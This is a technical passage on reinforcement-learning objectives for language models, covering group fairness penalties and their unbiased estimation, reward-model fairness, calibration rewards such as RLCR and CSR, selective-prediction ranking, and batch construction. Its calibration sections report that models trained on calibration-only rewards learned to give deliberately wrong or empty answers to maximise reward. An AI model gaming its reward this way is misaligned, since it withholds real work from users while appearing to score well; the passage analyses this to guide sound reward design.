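Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object to matched pairs because of cases like the one in the second row. Users rarely state their group, and different groups ask different questions. But if one group's questions are harder, equal average quality across groups may require worse answers to the easier questions. Demographic parity is therefore a sensible goal only when the prompts are comparable.

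Both objectives are cross-prompt, but in the matched-pair version each prompt depends on only one other, so a batch needs just the two members of a pair.

### The gradient of the squared gap

Write g for the gap m_A − m_B. The chain rule gives

```
∇g² = 2g ( ∇m_A − ∇m_B )

∇m_A = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) | x in group A ]
```

To shrink the gap g, which is group A's mean reward minus group B's, one multiplies each reward in A by −2g and each reward in B by +2g, then averages within each group. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4, g is 0.2, so a correct response with reward 1 receives −0.4 in A and +0.4 in B.

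Used alone, this reward closes the gap partly by making answers for group A worse, so developers normally combine it with average reward. For two equally large groups and the objective ½(m_A + m_B) − c·g², the weight on improving A is ½ − 2cg and the weight on improving B is ½ + 2cg. With g = 0.2 and c = 1, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9. At the same gap, if c exceeds 1.25, the weight on A becomes negative and training lowers A's success rate.

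### Estimating the gap

The gap is unknown, and squaring an estimate of it adds bias. Suppose a batch contains eight prompts from each group with one response each, and rewards are 0 or 1. The variance of a single reward is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both groups, so

```
E[ ĝ² ] = g² + 0.24/8 + 0.24/8 = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10
```

On average, the plug-in estimate is 2.5 times the true squared gap. The standard deviation of ĝ is √0.06 ≈ 0.245, which is larger than the gap of 0.2.

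| Responses per group | Average plug-in estimate | Standard deviation of the gap | Batches in which the gap has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 14% |
| 32 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 4% |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.061 | Under 0.1% |

In another 14% of batches of eight per group, the estimated gap is exactly zero.

The bias also changes which policy scores best. With eight responses per group, two groups with equal success rates of 0.5 have an average plug-in penalty of 0.0625. Groups with success rates of 0.2 and 0 have an average penalty of 0.06, because their outcomes vary less. Training on this penalty therefore favors a model that succeeds less often and is less fair.

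The remedy is to estimate the gap and the gradient from different data. Split the batch into two halves that both contain prompts from each group. Compute the gap ĝ₁ on the first half, and use it to weight the responses in the second:

```
estimate = 2ĝ₁ · ( average of r ∇log π over A, second half
                 − average of r ∇log π over B, second half )
```

Because the halves are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, 2g(∇m_A − ∇m_B), which is the true gradient. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses every response.

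The split must be by prompt. If two responses to the same prompt fall in different halves, both depend on that prompt's difficulty, so the halves are not independent.

Estimating the gap from half the batch makes it noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the example. Leaving out only the response being scored reduces this to about 0.25. With one response per prompt, averaging the split estimate over every possible split gives exactly the leave-one-out estimate, so the leave-one-out estimate is never noisier than a single split. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* uses the leave-one-out estimate for matched pairs.

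The estimate of the gap is still noisy after the bias is removed. Reducing its standard deviation to half the gap takes 48 responses per group when the gap is 0.2, and about 800 when the gap has shrunk to 0.05. Most batches are too small for that, so in practice the gap has to be estimated over several training steps.

In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) proved that, for ordinary predictive models, a broad class of plug-in unfairness penalties is biased upward. For MMD-type squared distances, they derived gradients that are unbiased when each batch contains at least two people from each group. In a regression experiment with batches of four, training with the biased gradient stalled at a relatively high test loss after about 500 examples. With batches of 50, the biased method kept improving, but slowly. The unbiased method worked best with the small batches.

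### Multipliers

The multipliers that Agarwal and colleagues used for fair classification also avoid the square here. The developer limits the gap to ε in each direction and attaches a multiplier to each limit:

```
maximise ½(m_A + m_B)   subject to   m_A − m_B ≤ ε   and   m_B − m_A ≤ ε

weight on A: ½ − λ      weight on B: ½ + λ      λ = λ₁ − λ₂

λ₁ ← max( 0, λ₁ + η(ĝ − ε) )
λ₂ ← max( 0, λ₂ + η(−ĝ − ε) )
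```

As in their method, each step is linear while the multipliers λ are fixed. The estimated gap affects only the multipliers, where it isn't squared. The multipliers also add up gaps from many batches, which cancels much of the noise.

A squared penalty pushes less hard as the gap shrinks, so training can converge before the gap closes. A multiplier λ keeps growing until the gap is within the limit, but it can overshoot. If λ exceeds ½, the model gets more reward for wrong answers in group A than for right ones.

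Because information passes from step to step, a batch may not have to include examples from both groups. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that its algorithm for fair classification converges with batches of any size, including a single example.

### The worst-off group

A worst-group objective maximises the lowest group mean. For two groups,

```
min(m_A, m_B) = ½(m_A + m_B) − ½|m_A − m_B|
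```

This is the multiplier objective with λ fixed at ½ whenever A is ahead and at −½ whenever B is ahead. All the weight goes to whichever group is behind, so it jumps from one group to the other when the lead changes. The table compares the weights at success rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Objective | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward with a multiplier of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
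| Average reward minus the squared gap | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worst group | 0 | 1 |

A worst-group objective never rewards wrong answers in the better-off group, but it also doesn't require equality, since it ranks success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 above 0.4 and 0.4. The objective is also hard to estimate. With eight responses per group, the lower of the two observed means averages 0.37 instead of 0.40, and in 14% of batches all the weight goes to the better-off group.

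*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies a worst-group objective to the policy. It groups people by their preferences, gives each group its own reward model, and trains the policy to maximise the lowest group's average reward minus a KL penalty. Song and colleagues note that this assumes all groups ask the same questions. The result also depends on putting the reward models on a common scale. Preference comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group appears worst off.

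*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also acts on the policy but needs no reward model. It applies a robust objective to groups' preference data and weights the gradient of DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This protects the group whose recorded preferences the model fits worst, which may not be the group that gets the worst answers.

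### Group gaps in reward models

Song and colleagues tested reward models for unfairness. They took the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers from each of eight academic fields, treated each field as an occupational group, and had eight reward models score each abstract as a response to a request for one. They assumed that abstracts written by experts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

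All eight reward models showed statistically significant differences between fields. Depending on the model, the largest gap between two fields was about 10% to 263% of the overall mean. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a general benchmark, had the smallest percentages, and Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models tend to be fairer.

This conclusion depends on an arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to all rewards changes the percentage. One model's percentage was negative. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, isn't affected by such a constant. By that measure, the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest differences between fields of the eight models.

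A gap in average rewards may also have no effect on training. Adding 5 to every reward for physics prompts would create a large group gap, but centring removes it.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* separates the harmless part of such a gap from the harmful part. Its reward model, Skywork, scored identical responses about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white or male person instead of a black or female one. This difference cancels in GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also got a bonus, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, under the prompt that had produced them. This bonus doesn't cancel, because it rewards tailoring the answer to the group.

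### Whether a fair reward model makes a fair policy

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) use multipliers to train a fairer reward model. In their version of demographic parity, the reward model's average probability of choosing the response that annotators preferred must be about equal across groups. They compare every group with one reference group, so the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of groups instead of its square.

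They also state a theorem that fairness transfers from the reward to the policy. With the same reference model and KL penalty, a policy trained on the constrained reward should be at least as fair as one trained on the unconstrained reward, up to a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller disparity in the reward always gives a smaller disparity in the policy.

A counterexample shows that this assumption is false. Suppose a model approves or refuses applications, and annotators compare the two responses equally often for each group. They prefer approval in 80% of comparisons for group A and 94.1% for group B, or odds of 4 and 16. An unconstrained reward model reproduces these odds. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of approval by 4 for group A and by 16 for group B.

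| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model approves | 50% | 20% |
| Unconstrained reward model prefers approval | 80% | 94.1% |
| Resulting policy approves | 80% | 80% |
| Constrained reward model prefers approval | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Resulting policy approves | 87.5% | 43.5% |

The unconstrained reward model happens to correct the reference model's bias, and its policy has a gap of zero. However, this reward model violates the constraint, because its average probability of choosing the preferred response is 68% in group A and 89% in group B. The best reward model that satisfies the constraint has an average probability of 72.5% in both groups, and its policy has a gap of 44 points.

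Identical preferences in both groups would not be enough either. If the reward multiplied both groups' odds of approval by 4, approval would rise from 50% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 50% in the other, leaving the gap at 30 points. A fair reward model therefore doesn't guarantee fair outputs, because the policy also depends on the reference model.

Choi and colleagues didn't test the transfer directly, since they used the reward models to score multiple-choice answers and rerank samples, not to train a policy. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes, the demographic-parity version reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2b, and by smaller amounts for two other models. These reductions are relative to the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from training on preferences rather than from the constraint.

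BBQ can also miss bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that ordinary GRPO reduced bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions but lowered every score for equal treatment in open-ended answers.

### Training the policy directly

That paper's own method adds a correction to each response's GRPO advantage. The correction is the product of a constant, the estimated gap between the mean rewards of two matched prompts, and the response's centred reward. In the method's final version, a program swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the responses to one prompt so that the reward model can score both sets of responses under the same prompt. This removes any constant preference for one group's prompts.

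The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained for 1,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Three language models judged its open-ended answers for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for unrequested remarks about the person's group. The final version scored highest, but every method tested only slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning. Doubling the strength of the correction narrowed the gap on DiscrimEval but lowered the reward and the judges' scores.

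Some questions call for different answers for different groups, such as questions about health risks that vary by sex. When training included these questions but applied the correction only to the other pairs, the answers to them stayed about as good as before training. However, the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as under ordinary GRPO.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* equalises the amount of information in paired answers, but two equally informative answers could still recommend different careers to men and women. The paper used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 870 gendered questions about jobs, education, investment and health.

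A summary of many documents can be fair on its own, by covering positive and negative reviews equally well, even if a collection of such summaries favours one side overall. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, address fairness at both levels with FairPO, which trains the policy on pairs of fairer and less fair summaries. FairPO estimates from recent training steps which views the summaries have underrepresented, and gives more weight to preferred summaries that cover those views more fully.

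The table shows what these weights add. Lower numbers are fairer, and each is an average over three datasets of reviews and tweets.

| Model | Within summaries, no weights | Within summaries, with weights | Across summaries, no weights | Across summaries, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.42 | 4.39 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.37 | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.34 | 4.15 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

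The weights reduced unfairness across summaries by more than a third but reduced unfairness within summaries by at most 5%. Selecting fairer individual summaries did not by itself remove the overall imbalance.

When the output is a single yes or no, a developer can penalise the gap between groups without sampling answers. Cherepanova and colleagues read the probability of "yes" directly from the model and trained 50 artificial prompt tokens to reduce the absolute difference in that probability between men and women in each batch. On the census task, this raised Mistral 7B's ratio of selection rates from 0.36 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 83% to 75%. On a newer income dataset, the ratio barely changed.

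## Calibration and ranking by confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Like group fairness, calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong answer at 70% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over confidence bins, often ten of equal width:

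```
ECE = Σ_m ( share of answers in bin m ) · | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |
```

Suppose a model answers ten different questions, each with a confidence of 0.7. If five answers are right, correcting a wrong answer lowers the calibration error from 0.2 to 0.1. If seven are right, correcting a wrong answer raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.1, even though the model has become more accurate.

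ECE also jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge. With an edge at 0.8, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.79 and a right one with 0.81 have an ECE of 0.49. Raising the wrong answer's confidence to 0.80 puts both answers in one bin, where their errors partly cancel, and ECE drops to 0.305. ECE has no first variation at such a jump, so there is none to use as a reward. Small samples also bias ECE upward. For example, a perfectly calibrated bin of ten answers at 0.7 has an average measured error of 0.11.

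A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a model that stated 85–100% confidence on nearly every question in every dataset. It happened to look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which every model in the comparison was right about 90% of the time. Papers on calibration therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a model whose confidence never varies.

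### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated confidence q and the correctness c, which is 1 or 0. Its average is linear because the confidence is part of the response, but it still measures calibration. Let a(q) be the accuracy of all answers given with confidence q. Then

```
E[ (q − c)² ] = E[ (q − a(q))² ] + E[ a(q)(1 − a(q)) ]
```

The first term is a squared calibration error. The second term is small when a(q) is close to 0 or 1, which means the confidence is informative. Each term alone is cross-prompt, because a(q) averages over every prompt that received confidence q. But the squares of a(q) cancel when the terms are added, so the sum is an average over individual responses.

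For example, suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, with equally many of each.

| Confidence on easy and hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the first two rows, but the Brier score does. The confidences in the last row rank answers as well as those in the second, despite being badly calibrated.

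### RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

```
r = c − (q − c)²
```

With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With 0.3, they earn 0.51 and −0.09. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

```
2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²
```

The best confidence is therefore q = p. Setting q = p leaves p², which increases with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. The paper proves both properties.

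An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the probability p needs some interpretation. A policy that could adjust its response to each prompt separately would do best by giving every right answer a confidence of 1. Lower confidence is better only because the model can't distinguish some of the questions it will get right from others it will get wrong. Calibration still comes from many prompts, but through the parameters they share rather than through the objective.

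The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with 32 responses per prompt and no division by the standard deviation. One training set contained 15,000 mathematics problems. The other contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of these questions, one or both of those paragraphs were missing. The last column of the table shows ECE on six other datasets after training on HotpotQA.

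| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy that always states 100% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, and the model trained on correctness alone came close to doing this. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

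The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether an answer is right. In mathematics it matched RLCR on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67), so RLCR's main advantage there is that it needs only one model.

RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence, but most of the calibration gain comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

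### Rewarding calibration alone

Without the correctness term, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p) if the model reports p as its confidence. For p = 0.7, this is −0.21, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the maximum. Answering wrong on purpose is therefore the best policy on every question the model isn't certain about.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this by taking the model with 63% accuracy and continuing to train it on the Brier score alone. Accuracy and ECE both fell to zero, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, saw the same collapse in accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets. With either the Brier score or the logarithmic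 score as the only reward for the answer and its confidence, accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty. (The logarithmic score is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one.)

A large enough correctness reward prevents the collapse. Suppose a right answer given with confidence q earns f(q), a wrong one earns g(q), and reporting confidence honestly is optimal. Tan and colleagues show that the expected reward for honest reporting then changes at a rate of f(p) − g(p) as p, the probability of being right, rises. This difference is smallest at p = 0, so the correctness reward is large enough if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero.

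At zero confidence, the Brier score alone gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails the requirement that a right answer score at least as high as a wrong one. RLCR gives 0 for both and just passes. Doubling its Brier term lowers the reward for a right answer to −1, so it fails. Correctness plus the logarithmic score fails at any positive weight on the logarithmic term, because the penalty for a right answer grows without bound as the confidence q approaches zero.

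The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. If the model's chance of being right is below the threshold in the second column, giving up earns more than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Brier score only | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
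| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | Never | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 0.5 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 0.65 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

With the two failing combinations, the model lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, as expected from the thresholds. But it kept most of its accuracy on hard BigMath problems, although it solves only about a third of them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, and that model reached 59.5% accuracy with no sign of giving up. An incentive to give up is evidently dangerous, but training doesn't always lead a model to do so.

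Two other methods prevent the collapse. One keeps the logarithmic score but weights it at about 0.19 and stops the confidence from getting too close to zero. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The other applies the calibration reward only to the tokens after the answer, so the model can't earn it by changing the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this kept accuracy at 62.0% with an ECE of 0.08.

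A reward that passes the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One such reward gives q, the model's confidence, for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence heavily. On easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was 33.1% with this reward, compared with 53.1% with a reward for correctness alone.

### Confidence from agreement

A model can also express confidence without stating it. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, one can read that as 70% confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* trains this kind of confidence with a method called CSR, which samples eight responses per question and uses a language model to judge which are correct and which mean the same thing. CSR adds a calibration reward to the usual reward for correctness. This calibration reward is the share of the other responses that agree with a response if it is correct, and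 the share that disagree if it is wrong.

The objective is within-prompt, because the reward compares only responses to the same question. (Measuring the ECE of the resulting confidences still requires many questions.) If a question has one right answer and all wrong answers differ, the average calibration reward is

```
p · p + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p + p²
```

This equals 1 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so eight different wrong answers score as well as eight right ones. In the paper, a Llama model trained on the calibration reward alone fell from 19% to about 3% accuracy on HotpotQA within 2,000 examples.

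Adding a correctness reward helps, but the weight λ on the calibration reward matters. With success rate p, a right answer earns 1 + λp, and a wrong answer that differs from all the others earns λ. CSR raises λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, such wrong answers earn more than right ones whenever p is below 1/6 (ignoring a small effect of centring). This may be one reason Llama reached only 27% accuracy on HotpotQA with CSR, compared with 31% when trained on correctness alone.

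The calibration reward is also not a proper scoring rule, because honest confidence doesn't maximize the expected reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 times the agreement plus 0.4 times the disagreement, which is highest when all responses agree. The reward pushes agreement toward 0 or 1, so the theory doesn't guarantee calibration, and the evidence for CSR is empirical. The table gives averages over four question-answering datasets.

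| Training | Llama 8B, ECE | Llama 8B, AUROC | Qwen 7B, ECE | Qwen 7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 |

CSR did best on both measures. However, its confidence comes from 16 sampled answers per question, while RLCR's comes from a single response, so the comparison partly reflects how much evidence each method uses.

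### Ranking answers by confidence

Some uses of confidence need only a ranking. In *selective prediction*, a system answers the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. The confidences affect AURC only through their order, so a model can have a good AURC and poor calibration.

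An error by the j-th most confident of N answers counts at every coverage of j answers or more:

```
AURC = (1/N) Σ_j w_j · error_j,   w_j = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N
```

With four answers, the weights from most to least confident are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. If one answer is wrong, AURC is 0.06 when that answer is the least confident and 0.52 when it is the most confident. The objective isn't linear even when each answer states its confidence, because an answer given with 80% confidence may rank first or last, depending on the confidence of the answers to other prompts.

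Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, estimate the ranks from a pooled batch. Their method, RLSR, works as follows:

1. Sample 32 responses to each of 48 prompts, each with a stated confidence.
2. Rank all 1,536 responses together by confidence and compute their weights.
3. Give a right answer a reward of w_j and a wrong one −w_j.
4. Subtract the mean reward for each prompt and update the model as usual.

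AURC penalises only errors, so using it directly as a reward would give every right answer zero, whatever its confidence. Rewarding right answers as well doesn't change which ranking is best, because the weights always have the same sum. But treating the ranks as constants omits part of the gradient, because moving one answer up moves others down. In a large pool where a share e of answers is wrong at every rank, the exact first variation of −AURC is e·w for a right answer and −(1 − e)·w for a wrong one. RLSR's reward is proportional to this only if half the answers are wrong.

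Suppose instead that 10% of answers are wrong. Under RLSR, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6w, which encourages more confidence. Under the exact first variation, its expected reward is −0.1w, which encourages less confidence because the answer is less reliable than average. RLSR thus raises the confidence of any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The expected reward is larger for more reliable answers, which may be why the method still improves the ranking.

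The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions like those in its training data. The accuracy columns cover only the most confident 10% of answers.

| Training | HotpotQA AURC | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA accuracy | Maths AURC | Maths ECE | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% |
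| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% |

On both tasks, RLSR had the best ranking and RLCR had the best calibration. Overall accuracy was similar, so RLSR's advantage comes mainly from ordering the answers better. On HotpotQA, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on questions that all three models got right and 0.52 on questions that all three got wrong. RLCR's averages were 0.45 and 0.39.

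The number of prompts in the pool seems to matter more than the number of responses per prompt. Cutting the prompts from 48 to 32 left AURC on HotpotQA unchanged but raised it from 0.41 to 0.47 on unfamiliar datasets. Halving the responses per prompt instead raised AURC on the unfamiliar datasets only to 0.42, even though this left a smaller pool.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions. They chose a confidence threshold on one set of questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on another. RLSR reached 78.9% and RLCR 72.2%, but they answered only 3.0% and 1.4% of the 1,273 questions. RLSR therefore got about 30 of 38 right and RLCR about 13 of 18, which is too few answers to tell which method is more accurate.

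A developer who can decide how heavily to penalise errors doesn't need ranks. Tan and colleagues analyse a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. Each response has a fixed reward, so the objective is linear. Averaging this rule over all values of t, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives exactly RLCR's reward.

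## Building batches for each class

Luo and colleagues rank 1,536 responses together before assigning a reward to any of them, while a developer can train a model on average reward one response at a time. The class of an objective therefore affects how a developer should allocate a sampling budget and when the training software can split up the work.

### Many prompts or many responses

Suppose one training step has a budget of 512 responses. The table assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each of two user groups has half of the prompts.

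| Prompts × responses per prompt | Standard deviation of the estimated gap between groups | Prompts with both right and wrong responses | Sets of eight per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 1 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 × 4 | 0.063 | 77 | 0 |
| 64 × 8 | 0.081 | 50 | 1 |
| 16 × 32 | 0.149 | 15 | 10.5 million |

A cross-prompt objective such as the squared gap works best with many prompts, because a second response to the same prompt adds little information about the rest of the group. Training for pass@8 without bias needs at least eight responses per prompt. A linear objective works with any split of the batch between prompts and responses per prompt, though with one response per prompt the baseline has to come from earlier steps.

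*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also finds that more prompts are better, using a bound that assumes every response takes the same compute. It then adds the compute needed to read each prompt, which the software reads only once however many responses it generates. The best number of responses per prompt then grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio between the compute for reading a prompt and the compute for generating a response. If that ratio rises eightfold, the best number of responses quadruples.

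In experiments, the best groups were larger than these arguments suggest. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models, mainly with GRPO. On problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, with 8,192 responses per step, the best group size grew with the number of training steps. Varying only the group size changed the validation reward by 9.2%, while varying only the number of prompts changed it by 1.9%. On hard problems, the two effects were similar (3.1% and 2.2%), and the best split between group size and number of prompts followed no steady trend.

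Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups to interference between prompts. With the same total number of responses per problem, groups of 8 left more problems almost unsolved than groups of 128. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute, since it gives hard prompts more relative weight as groups grow. But the trend also appeared under PPO, so the division is probably not the whole explanation.

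Prompts can also get unequal numbers of responses. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate and divides the response budget to minimise the variance of the gradient. Pilot-Commit, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), samples a few responses to each prompt, then uses the rest of the budget on the prompts that look informative. GRPO needed up to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the target accuracy.

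Drawing more responses for some prompts than for others can change the objective by accident. If the software averages over all responses at once, prompts with more responses get more weight, so it should average within each prompt first. Skipping prompts also changes their weights. Suppose a method draws four pilot responses per prompt, continues only if they include both right and wrong answers, and trains only on the later responses. If p is the prompt's success rate, its average weight is the probability of continuing, 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. This is 0.88 when p is 0.5 but only 0.04 when p is 0.01, so a linear objective becomes a within-prompt one that gives hard prompts little weight.

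### What to compute before splitting the gradient

A whole batch rarely fits in memory, so the software computes gradients on several machines, or on one small sub-batch after another, and adds them up. For a linear objective, it can split the batch in any way and needs no shared statistic. (A leave-one-out baseline does use the rollout group, but only to reduce noise.)

For a within-prompt objective, the software needs the rewards of the whole rollout group before it computes credit for any response. If it splits a group of eight between two machines, and each computes leave-one-out credit for pass@k from only its own four responses, training optimizes pass@4 instead of pass@8.

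A cross-prompt objective needs statistics from the whole batch, such as group means or ranks. Sharing these takes little communication. To compute the gap between two groups, each machine sends four numbers: the total reward and the number of responses for each group. If machines send only their means, the combined mean can be far off. For example, if one machine has a single correct response from a group and another has nine wrong ones, the average of their means is 0.5, but the group's mean is 0.1.

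It is safest to score every response, compute the shared statistics, and turn them into one multiplier per response before splitting the batch across machines. The multipliers are then constants, so the gradient is a sum over responses, and any number of machines can each compute part of it.

### Averaging a penalty over sub-batches

The usual mistake is to compute a squared gap separately in each sub-batch and average the results. Suppose group A succeeds 15% of the time and group B 5%, so the true squared gap is 0.01. A batch has 16 responses from each group, each to a different prompt. The variance of a single reward is 0.1275 in A and 0.0475 in B, so

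```
computed once:                E[ĝ²] = 0.01 + 0.175/16 = 0.021

average of four sub-batches:  E[ĝ²] = 0.01 + 0.175/4  = 0.054
```

Averaging reduces the noise in the penalty but not the bias of each sub-batch, so the bias is four times as large. The last two columns of the table show how fast the average penalty changes as each group's success rate rises.

| Penalty | Average value | Change as A improves | Change as B improves |
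|---|---|---|---|
| True squared gap | 0.010 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Computed once | 0.021 | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| Averaged over four sub-batches | 0.054 | +0.38 | +0.03 |

With four sub-batches, the penalty rises even when the weaker group improves, because success rates near zero produce less sampling noise. Minimising the penalty would make the model worse for both groups.

The split-batch estimator avoids this, since an average of unbiased estimates is still unbiased. But it is noisier when confined to sub-batches, and it doesn't work for absolute gaps or quantiles. For those, and for groups with few examples, the extra data can come from earlier training steps.

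### Running averages

Wang, Fang and Liu (2014), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent*, study objectives of the form f(E[g(θ)]), a non-linear function of an average. For the squared gap, g gives the two group means and f squares their difference. An unbiased gradient would require the exact averages, which are unknown, so the method keeps a running estimate u and updates it together with the model:

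```
u ← (1 − β) u + β · ĝ(θ)

θ ← θ − α · ∇ĝ(θ) · ∇f(u)
```

Here ĝ(θ) is the current batch's estimate of the averages, ∇ĝ(θ) is its estimate of their gradients, and α is the learning rate. For the squared gap, the usual reward multipliers use u_A − u_B in place of the true gap.

The choice of β is a tradeoff between noise and lag. In the earlier fairness example, the success rates are near 0.6 and 0.4, with eight responses per group. Suppose training shrinks the gap by 0.001 per step.

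| β | Standard deviation of the estimated gap | Lag behind the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current batch only) | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.099 |

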